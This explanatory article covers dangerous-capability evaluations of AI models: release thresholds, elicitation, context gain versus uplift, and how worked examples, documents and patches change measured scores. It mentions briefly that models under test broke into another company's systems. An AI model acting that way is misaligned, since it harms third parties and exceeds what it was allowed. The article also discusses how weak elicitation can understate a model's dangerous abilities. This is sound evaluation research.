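# Dangerous-capability evaluations and the examples, documents and instructions that users supply

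## What these evaluations measure and what users add

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Most of the models tested are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. The harms involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research faster than people can oversee it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Governments also run them. The UK's AI Security Institute began building its testing team in November 2023 and has tested several models before their public release.

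Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could help a particular person bring about a particular outcome, while ordinary benchmarks measure whether it can perform a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model enables a given actor to accomplish, compared with the tools that actor already has. A clear explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone with no centrifuges or uranium, but it may do more for a state with a civilian nuclear industry. A high score on a hard test therefore doesn't show that a model is dangerous until someone connects the score to a person, a task and a harm.

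### From a score to a release decision

Developers make that connection through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must take particular protective steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes thresholds as the industry's usual way of deciding how much risk to accept. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, nine of which use thresholds.

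Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company starts with a threat model, which is an account of how someone could get from using the model to causing severe harm. It then uses the threat model to write a threshold in words. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than tools available in 2021 would have given. Staff then run evaluations meant to detect that level of ability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development.

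Most companies do not use a fixed percentage to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states its thresholds in words, and the company acknowledges there that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Two developers, xAI and Magic, rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks. The UK institute would like to decide beforehand which results count as crossing a threshold, but it describes this as a long-term goal.

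A recent case shows how a threshold works in practice. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded from evaluations of an unreleased model called Astra that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring. It also stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes partly to the Astra finding and partly to an incident in which models under test had broken into another company's systems. By September 1, OpenAI had run more evaluations, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

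OpenAI acted in August because it could no longer rule the ability out. For most models, the developer's tests find too little ability to worry about, so the developer releases them with lighter safeguards. That reasoning is only as reliable as the tests are at detecting an ability the model has.

### Question sets, agent tasks and trials with people

In the simplest format, evaluators send the model a few hundred questions on, say, laboratory troubleshooting, and count how many it answers correctly. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark. For open-ended ones, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes having a second language model mark the answers using a rubric written by domain experts, and checking its marks against human ones. Such tests take only days and can cover many topics, but they don't look much like real use.

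In an agent task, the model has to achieve a goal using a harness, which is software that gives it tools, files and repeated turns so that it can try a step, look at the result and try again. A common form in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent has to find text hidden in a target computer system. A program can score the exercise by checking whether the agent found the text.

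Trials with human participants measure how well people perform with a model's help. Researchers give one group access to a model and leave another with existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well the groups do on a safe task that resembles a step towards harm. These trials are slow and expensive, and the institute does not think it practical to run one for every ability of concern. It also uses expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model in a more open-ended way. It plans to run the cheap automated tests first and to bring in the experts and the human trials when the early results look surprising or worrying.

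*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts developers' uses of these formats by the conclusion they support. If a developer only needs to show that a new model is no more capable than an older one already judged safe, a question set may be enough. If the new model is stronger, the developer can test whether it removes a specific obstacle that experts think holds attackers back. The most demanding option is to simulate a long stretch of a threat scenario and measure how often people complete it with and without the model.

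The most relevant difference between the formats here is who decides what the model reads. The evaluator writes every word of a question set. In an agent task, the evaluator chooses what the environment contains, though an agent with web access may fetch more. In a human trial, the participants write the prompts and can paste in any material they have found that the rules allow.

A bare question may not bring out a model's best work, so evaluators try to get the best performance they can from it, which is called elicitation. This can involve better prompts, tools or harnesses, or fine-tuning, which is extra training on the kind of task in the test. The AI Security Institute counts the documents placed in a prompt among its elicitation methods, and it admits that it is far from being able to claim it has reached the limit of what a motivated user could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum suggests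 that elicitation should match what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources. Applying that standard requires knowing what people outside the laboratory actually give a model.

### What users put in front of the model

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they do not change while it answers a user. The model can still get better at a task because of something in the prompt, meaning the text and files it receives with the request. This improvement is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while that material is in the prompt. Supplied material is anything a user adds to the request to help the model with the task. The three main kinds are examples, documents and instructions.

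A chemistry student who wants to work out how much acid a sample of vinegar contains might copy a solved textbook exercise about a different sample into the prompt and put her own problem underneath. The solved exercise is a demonstration, or worked example. It shows the model the method and the form of a good answer without the user having to describe them. Researchers call a prompt with no demonstrations zero-shot, one with a handful few-shot, and one with hundreds or more many-shot.

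She could instead paste in a document, such as a page from the manual of the laboratory's pH meter, or add a hint, such as a line reminding the model to correct for dilution. Neither contains a finished solution. A document gives the model facts that it may never have learned or may recall inaccurately, and a hint points to a step it might otherwise miss.

The third kind, the skill package, is for agents. Suppose the student's laboratory keeps a folder with its written procedure for this measurement, a short script that converts readings into concentrations, and a table of reference values. The folder is a skill package if an agent can open it while working. The agent can consult the procedure when it reaches the relevant step, and it can run the script. Some of the help then involves no learning, because the script does arithmetic that the model would otherwise have to get right itself.

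Real material often mixes these kinds. A laboratory's procedure, for example, may end with a solved example. A more serious complication is leakage, which occurs when the supplied material contains the answer to the test item. If a solved textbook exercise is also on the test, the model only has to copy the solution, and its score no longer measures ability. Evaluators face a version of this problem when they develop prompts and tools. The AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for this development and for scoring the model, because using the same tasks for both would overstate what the model can do.

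### Context gain, normalized gain and uplift

The simplest way to put a number on the help is to run the same model on the same tasks twice, with the supplied material and without it, and subtract:

$$\text{context gain} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of tasks the model gets right. Everything else has to stay the same, including the harness and the number of attempts, or the difference will also include the effects of those changes.

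A difference in points is hard to compare across models that start from different places, because a model that already gets 90% right cannot gain more than 10 points. Normalized gain divides the context gain by the room that was left:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}}{1 - s_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks without supplied material and 55% with it. The context gain is 15 percentage points. The model failed 60% of the tasks without the material, so the normalized gain, which is the share of those failures that the material removed, is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. A stronger model that goes from 80% to 85% has a context gain of only 5 points but the same normalized gain.

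That is a net figure, so the material may have helped the model solve 20 more tasks in a hundred while making it fail 5 that it used to get right. Both measures are negative if the material causes more failures than it fixes, as a misleading document can. Normalized gain also becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, a model that goes from 98 right to 99 has a normalized gain of 50% because of one question. It is safer to look at the two scores used to calculate the ratio as well as the ratio itself.

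Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than without it. Writers on evaluation often also use the word for a rise in a model's own score. This causes confusion, because context gain compares a model with itself, while uplift compares people who have the model with people who don't. The size of the uplift depends on what people without the model have instead. The AI Security Institute uses existing tools such as internet search as its baseline, while OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers' baselines vary and change over time, so the total risk could gradually increase without anyone noticing.

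Either uplift or context gain can be large while the other is small. A manual page might raise the model's score on vinegar problems by 15 points but not help a student who doesn't own the manual, can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, or mishandles the sample. A complete beginner might get a lot of help from a model that needs no supplied material, in which case uplift is high and the context gain is zero.

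### A lower bound, and the distance above it

If a model solves 40% of the tasks in a test without supplied material, it can solve at least that many. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that no evaluation can provide an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. One reason they give is in-context learning. A model might have some of the skills that a dangerous task requires and learn the others from its prompt. It might even fall just short on every component, and so look safe, but reach the required level when given the right material.

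This argument shows that there can be a gap between the test score and what users get, but not how big it is. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that the problem is more limited for misuse, because evaluators need to worry only about abilities that human users can draw out, and those users have limited time, knowledge and documents. The gap therefore has to be measured, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every model and task.

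The bound also applies to only some users. A person who asks a muddled question or pastes in a procedure with a mistake may get worse results than the test did. Many developers also evaluate versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. The score therefore describes what the model can do, which may be more than the public can get from the released product.

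Developers need to know how far the plain test score falls below the results that the best-equipped users get. If good notes raise a model's score from 40% to 42%, a developer can use the plain score with a small margin for error. If they raise it to 70%, the developer has tested something much weaker than what those users will have.

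## What developers and institutes give the model when they test it

Evaluators already give models a lot of material. In the newest tests, agents get datasets, source code, scientific software and, in one cybersecurity test, the patch that fixes the flaw they have to exploit. Solved examples are much rarer in developers' accounts, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was putting them into its question sets by early 2025. But testers seldom compare results with and without the supplied material, which is necessary to measure a context gain.

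### The newest system cards

A system card is a report on a new model's abilities, safeguards and test results, which the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, measures the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached it. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach the higher threshold.

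The table lists the material that Anthropic says it gave the model in its biology and chemistry tests, one cybersecurity test and one test of AI research. "None mentioned" means that Anthropic's description of the test doesn't mention any such material.

| Test | Solved examples or earlier attempts | Documents and data | Tools and web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by experts and non-experts | Not stated | Not stated | Web search and research tools |
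| Two long virology tasks; DNA-screening test | Left to earlier cards | Left to earlier cards | Left to earlier cards |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Left to earlier cards | Images in the questions | Left to earlier cards |
| RNA design, standard run | None mentioned | RNA sequences with measured scores | Graphics processor, Python libraries, 2 hours of tool use |
| RNA design, repeat run | Eight scored reports of earlier attempts | RNA sequences with measured scores | 24 hours of tool use |
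| Virus-shell prediction, reasoning only | None mentioned | The unmodified protein sequence | Graphics processor, machine-learning libraries, no internet |
| Virus-shell prediction, with a protein model | None mentioned | The unmodified protein sequence | As above, plus a ready-trained protein model |
| Virus-shell prediction, with a corpus | None mentioned | As above, plus public protein sequences | As for reasoning only |
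| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | None mentioned | The patch that fixes the flaw | The flawed software, up to 300 turns |
| CoBench (AI research) | None mentioned | Anthropic's past code, logs, messages and documentation | Not stated |

Developers and institutes routinely give the model data and software when they test it, but almost never solved examples. The test descriptions also don't mention skill packages or fine-tuning the model on tasks like those in the test. Chemistry has no automated test of its own, so the evidence there comes from experts who tried the model.

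OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, separates the biology and cybersecurity tests that inform a threshold decision from those that are only informational. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). At least one of OpenAI's newer biology tests, Bio-Probe, includes background material. In the company's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model reads an experiment's context and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The 21 results came from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model could not have memorised them. OpenAI calls the test exploratory. Because every trial includes the context,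 the score combines what the model already knew with what it learned from the context.

### Earlier attempts as supplied material

Anthropic's RNA design task is the clearest case of a developer adding something like worked examples to a biology test. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed laboratory measurement, and has to predict the scores of other sequences and then propose new ones that would score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied the task and has given it to 57 people since 2018. The scored sequences pair inputs with right answers, as demonstrations do, but the model is expected to write a prediction program and train it on them, much as a human candidate would, rather than learn the pattern just by reading them.

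In the repeat run, Anthropic also gave each model eight reports that an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, had written about its own attempts at the task, and the scores for those attempts. Anthropic told the models to improve on them. Mythos 5.1 did better in the repeat run on every measure. Its predecessors improved on every measure except the accuracy of predictions across all sequences, where the effect was marginal or negative.

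Some of the improvement may have come from the repeat run's larger budget rather than from the reports. The standard run allowed two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), while the repeat run allowed 24 hours and two million. Anthropic does not describe a run with the larger budget but without the reports, which would have separated the two effects.

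The reports also differ from ordinary demonstrations because they concern the same task. A user with a solved textbook exercise has to apply the method to a new problem, whereas a model reading these reports can build directly on whatever worked last time. The condition therefore reasonably imitates a research team that keeps notes and tries again. Anthropic presents it in this way, as an early sign of whether models can learn from previous attempts. It is less informative about a person who finds someone else's example of a similar problem.

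### A test run with and without extra resources

Anthropic came closer to a clean comparison in a test based on a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Dyno made 1,000 modified versions of the virus's protein shell, none of them published. The model estimates the probability that each version will assemble correctly. Anthropic scores how well these estimates rank working shells above failed ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

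Every run had the same time limit, processor and token allowance, but the extra resources differed across five conditions. In one, the model had only its own reasoning and standard software. In another, it also had ESM-2, a program already trained on protein sequences. In the other three, it had a collection of public sequences and was told to train such a program itself. Anthropic ran each condition eight times, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain differences between conditions.

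The extra resources could also mislead the models, because one of the collections covered a different variety of the virus and its patterns might not hold on the test. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the conditions that included this collection, while Mythos 5.1 did best of all the models with reasoning alone. Anthropic examined the attempts and found that both models had recognised the mismatch but corrected for it in different ways. The value of material that looks relevant therefore depends on whether the model notices what is wrong with it.

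These comparisons measure what a better-equipped user could gain, but they don't quite isolate in-context learning, because a ready-trained program is a tool and the sequence collections are raw material for building one. In its discussion, however, Anthropic compares models with each other within each condition and doesn't state how much each resource added. Its benchmark for notable ability applies only to the reasoning-only condition, where a model relying on its own knowledge must outperform a simple use of ESM-2. Mythos 5.1 passed, but a weaker model could fail and still do well once a user gave it the right data, and the headline result would not show this.

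OpenAI seems to use the same kind of test. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists an evaluation with an almost identical name among its biology tests, along with open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and a troubleshooting benchmark. If the two companies reported their test conditions in the same way, readers could compare how extra resources affect their models.

### What people brought to the exercises

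In expert red teaming and similar exercises, people decide what the model reads, so these tests are the most likely to include realistic material. Anthropic gave participants web search and research tools, and mostly used a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It doesn't record which papers, protocols or notes participants gave the model.

The results suggest that the user's contribution matters, though they can't show how much. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it zero, the rating for nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The experts may have worked on different scenarios, so their prompts alone can't explain the gap. Anthropic's own science fellows reported that they had to use their subject knowledge to frame questions before they got useful answers. The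 company lists the same problem among the model's weaknesses, since the model builds on whatever framing the user provides and answers poorly when the question is weak.

In another exercise, Anthropic supplied people skilled at prompting. Five teams, each combining a PhD biologist with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams had plant disease experts and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Because every team had both a language-model specialist and the model, the exercise can't separate the benefit of good prompting from that of the model.

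### Patches, code and company records

Technical documents are a normal part of some cybersecurity and research tests. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the patch that fixed it and a version of the software that still has the flaw. The patch is very informative because it shows where the programmers changed the code. An attacker targeting a known flaw on computers that haven't been updated could also have the patch, but there is no patch for an unknown flaw, so the score provides little evidence of how well the model would do at the harder job of finding one.

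Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 of the benchmark's 16 stages. Anthropic tested it both with a single uninterrupted attempt and with a harness that told it to keep going if it stopped before fully succeeding. Both setups included the patch, so the experiment can show the effect of telling the model to continue, but not the effect of supplying the patch.

Anthropic's CoBench supplies far more documents. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documentation from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The snapshot leaves out the cause they identified, which guards against leakage. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model cannot fully replace them.

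Even with all those records available, a model has to read the right ones, and a test measures almost nothing about a document's value if the agent never opens it. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this sort of work. One explanation Anthropic offers for the lower score is that Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations on the same token budget, though the company doesn't think this affected the score much.

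### How AISI draws out a model's best performance

AISI's question sets provide the strongest evidence against the premise. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, which Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes how staff divide the questions into training, validation and test sets to guard against leakage. They build few-shot prompts from the training set, compare techniques on the validation set, and then run the best combination on the test set.

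The institute found that models differ in which techniques improve their performance. Some respond particularly well to few-shot prompting, which means including examples in the prompt, while others are sensitive to settings such as temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. The institute therefore tunes its methods for each model and usually averages the grades of five answers per question. If examples are among the best techniques for a model, the final score includes their benefit. This is useful for finding the best a model can do, but the score alone doesn't show how many points came from the examples.

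Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would ideally repeat the process for each kind of user, allowing only techniques that user could realistically use. In practice, the institute does it once, with as many promising techniques as possible. They call this a compromise because the result estimates only what a highly skilled user might get. They also warn against exam-style questions, because a real user would bring a messier problem and perhaps a misconception.

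AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the whole institute a checklist for this sort of work. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study. They watch for leakage and for differences between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they score. During the experiment, they fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. They also have to report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed ideas.

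The techniques AISI names include prompts that break a task into steps, tools such as a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and groups of model instances that criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It does not name solved examples or reference documents, so a researcher could follow the summary closely without giving the model a manual. However, the instruction to try every useful technique could cover few-shot prompts, and AISI has elsewhere counted documents in the prompt as an elicitation method.

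AISI leaves the same gap when it describes attackers. It distinguishes them by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can afford, but not by the files they have. Subject knowledge helps a person write a good prompt and judge the answer, but it is separate from the documents they can supply. A beginner may have inherited an excellent laboratory manual, while an expert may be working from memory.

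### Outside testers and the time they have

Developers also bring in outside organisations, which often have to work quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran three tests of its own. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had an even shorter first round, described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on November 13, four days before the model's release.

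SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with no biological safeguards. Testing that variant deals with refusals, one cause of misleadingly low scores, but not with a shortage of good material to give the model. Collecting documents that resemble what a particular attacker would have, and checking them for leakage, takes time that a tester with a few days may not have.

METR also warns of the opposite error in its assessment. It found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks where the agent gets plentiful feedback and a clear score to improve. It tentatively thinks that much real AI research offers sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations do. A test environment can thus give a model more help than most users could, and the model's score may then overstate what it can do for them, though whether a test gives too much or too little help depends on which users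 it is compared with.

### Legal duties and company commitments

Laws in Europe and California mostly work through companies' own safety frameworks, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

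Under the Californian arrangement, the wording of a company's commitment matters a great deal. An outsider could check whether a company kept a promise to test a model with the documents a likely attacker would have, but a promise to use appropriate elicitation is much harder to break because it is vaguer.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how a company defines and measures unacceptable risk. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion in that part would still get only 39%, the lowest figure for any of the four parts. The grades measure written commitments, so a company may test more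 or less carefully than its score suggests.

Much of the trouble is vague language. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most use phrases such as "as appropriate" that leave them discretion. This also weakens any commitment about supplied material, because if a framework doesn't specify what result would count as dangerous, an outsider can't tell whether a ten-point gain from a set of documents should have changed the decision.

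Stelling and colleagues also point out that the risk from an unchanged model can rise after release, for example because someone builds a better harness. Newly published examples and procedures could have the same effect. A company would need to repeat its tests to notice the increase, even if it had given the model excellent material the first time.

### Signs of weak elicitation

Critics have accused developers of underestimating their models by eliciting performance badly, and several cases from 2024 and 2025 illustrate the problem. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. When other researchers repeated some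 of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind revised one of its own AI research results from about 0.15 to about 0.72 after it allowed for several attempts.

These cases make it hard to trust a low score without knowing how the tester got it. They are weaker evidence about supplied material, because the critics mostly complain about missing tools, single attempts, badly formatted answers and agents that give up too early, and better documents would fix few of these. Testing has since improved on some of these points. Anthropic's 2026 biology tests used eight attempts per condition, and its ExploitBench runs included the prompt to keep going.

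Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It says that getting the most scientific benefit from a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of language models. It also reports that better harnesses and prompts reduced some of Mythos 5.1's failures, but that gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort. Participants in the human exercises generally had web search, so access to public documents doesn't seem to have closed those gaps. An organisation's private protocols and records of failed experiments might do more to close them, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

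*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two 16-hour exercises in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2. In one, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in that time without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 did. Teams also reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic didn't necessarily attribute to the model's abilities. If poor software held the teams back, a better-organised group might achieve more with the same model. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews major system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher biology threshold. But he complains that Anthropic doesn't explain what result would have crossed it, and he doubts that these methods would catch a sudden jump in what people can do with a model.

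## Worked examples in the prompt

Developers' accounts of their tests seldom mention solved examples. Leaving examples out of the prompt makes the scores too low only if they would give the model something it doesn't already have. For recent models answering exam-style questions, the measured gain from examples is close to zero and sometimes negative. Examples still help with unfamiliar data, with some agent tasks, and in weaker models.

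### What a demonstration can convey

Suppose the chemistry student pastes a solved vinegar problem above her own. The simplest thing the model can learn from it is the answer format, such as a concentration on the last line, to three figures. The student can find the right number anywhere in the reply, but a marking program may miss it if the format is wrong. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their marking program looked for the answer after a particular symbol. The model scored 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with sixteen. When they instead had the model restate its final answer as a bare number, it scored 86.9% with one example. The model could already do the arithmetic, and the extra examples mostly taught it where to put the answer.

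An example can also show which task the user means. A model sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories may lack information about how the bank distinguishes two similar ones, and a few labelled messages may supply it faster than a description would.

An example that includes its working can convey a method. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use that method. They gave two Qwen3 reasoning models geometry problems with 128 solved examples, then replaced every solution with a copy of the first one, leaving the questions and final answers intact. Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.6% in the larger model and from 67.0% to 65.8% in the smaller one. With only 16 examples, the swap did not reduce accuracy. The models seem to have used some of the method in the solutions, but it added no more than a few percentage points of accuracy.

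Finally, examples can contain facts that the model lacks, as the scored RNA sequences in Anthropic's design task do.

Training can teach a model formats, common tasks and standard methods before it sees the prompt. A model that has already seen thousands of solved geometry problems is unlikely to gain much from eight more, but it can't have learned a laboratory's unpublished measurements. Worked examples therefore probably help more on some tasks than on others.

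As models improve, the gain from worked examples should shrink on familiar questions and last longer on unfamiliar material, and the experiments roughly support this.

### The early gains

Examples mattered much more to older models. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of examples in prompts to a 2020 paper on GPT-3, which found that including several raised accuracy across a wide range of tasks. In 2022, researchers began putting the reasoning as well as the answer into each example, a method they called chain-of-thought prompting. Another group found the same year that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also helped, without any examples. Worked examples did better than this instruction on the arithmetic benchmarks that allowed a comparison, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

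GPT-4 also gained from examples. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, it scored 78.9% without examples and 81.4% with five. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.2% with Medprompt, a method that combines examples chosen for each question with step-by-step reasoning and a vote among several attempts. The examples therefore account for only part of that rise.

By 2024, models could read much longer prompts, and researchers tried hundreds or thousands of examples. Accuracy kept rising on many tasks, sometimes to the level that fine-tuning achieves. *From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that it levelled off or fell on others.

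Developers now train models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, so a model often reasons this way without the worked examples that used to teach it. Zero-shot safety tests therefore miss less than they would if the earlier gains from those examples had carried over to current models.

### Six models, seven benchmarks, five prompts

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues at Stanford (2025) separated the effect of examples from that of step-by-step reasoning. They ran six models on seven benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project, including tests of school maths, graduate-level science and medicine. HELM scores many models on the same benchmarks, usually with one fixed prompt.

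Three of the five prompts had no examples: HELM's usual prompt, a reformatted version of it, and a version that told the model to reason step by step. The other two came from automatic searches. The first search ran the model on training questions, kept its correct answers as possible examples, tried random sets of up to three, and chose the set that did best on separate validation questions. The second, MIPROv2, also tried different wordings of the instructions. Neither search used the test questions.

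The table gives each model's average score across the seven benchmarks for four of the prompts.

| Model | HELM's usual prompt | Step by step, no examples | Examples from random search | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
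| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

The best prompt for each model scored about 6 points higher on average than HELM's usual one. Almost all of this improvement came from asking the model to reason. Once models were reasoning, the optimised examples raised the overall mean only from 66.2% to 66.3%, a context gain of 0.1 points and a normalized gain of about 0.3%. The one reasoning model, o3 Mini, got its highest score, 73.2%, from the reformatted prompt, which had neither examples nor an instruction to reason.

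Some individual scores changed more than these averages. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult questions, random search raised GPT-4o's score from 67.6% to 71.1%, while MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3's from 68.5% to 56.5%. That benchmark had only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions, so the searches had little data to use. Because MIPROv2 also changes the instructions, the examples may not have caused Llama's drop.

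The experiment is also a limited test of what users could supply. It allowed at most three examples, and the random search built them from questions the model had already answered correctly. Such examples can prompt a model to use a method it already has, but are unlikely to teach it a new one. A user could supply an expert's solution to a hard problem, which might help the model more.

### Strong models on familiar questions

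*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of improvement with open models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. Ordinary examples did not reliably improve the stronger models' results. Examples with solutions written by two more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than ordinary ones but rarely beat a prompt with no examples.

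Part of the apparent benefit of worked examples in earlier tests came from a marking error. Common evaluation software took the last number in a reply as the answer, even when the model had put its answer in a box earlier. Examples led models to end their replies in the expected way, which raised their scores. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the marking, models given eight examples generally did no better than models given none. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" also made little difference to the largest model they tried this on, which had 72 billion parameters. They conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples and follow the instructions. Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still improved significantly with examples.

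Examples can also make a capable model perform worse. In experiments by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral, a small model specialised in maths, scored 83.8% on GSM8K when given only the problem and at most 74.2% when also given example solutions from the dataset. With its own solutions as examples, it scored up to 83.6%, so the drop seems to come from copying someone else's style. The paper is from 2026, but its three models date from 2024.

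Nori and colleagues found a similar effect in o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. It scored 96.0% on MedQA without examples and significantly lower with five. On other medical tests, the effect of adding examples was mixed and on average negative. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar questions in the prompt may have confused the model. A model that scores 96% has almost no room to improve, so MedQA is a poor test of how much examples could help, but that doesn't explain why the score fell.

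Short examples may also lead to short reasoning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests of base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Longer solutions in the examples generally raised their maths scores. The developers used no examples for harder problems, because examples can limit how long a model reasons. But some models did much worse without examples, so no single prompt suited every model. Shorter reasoning isn't always a problem. When Chung and colleagues increased the number of geometry examples from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B reasoned 24% less and got more answers right.

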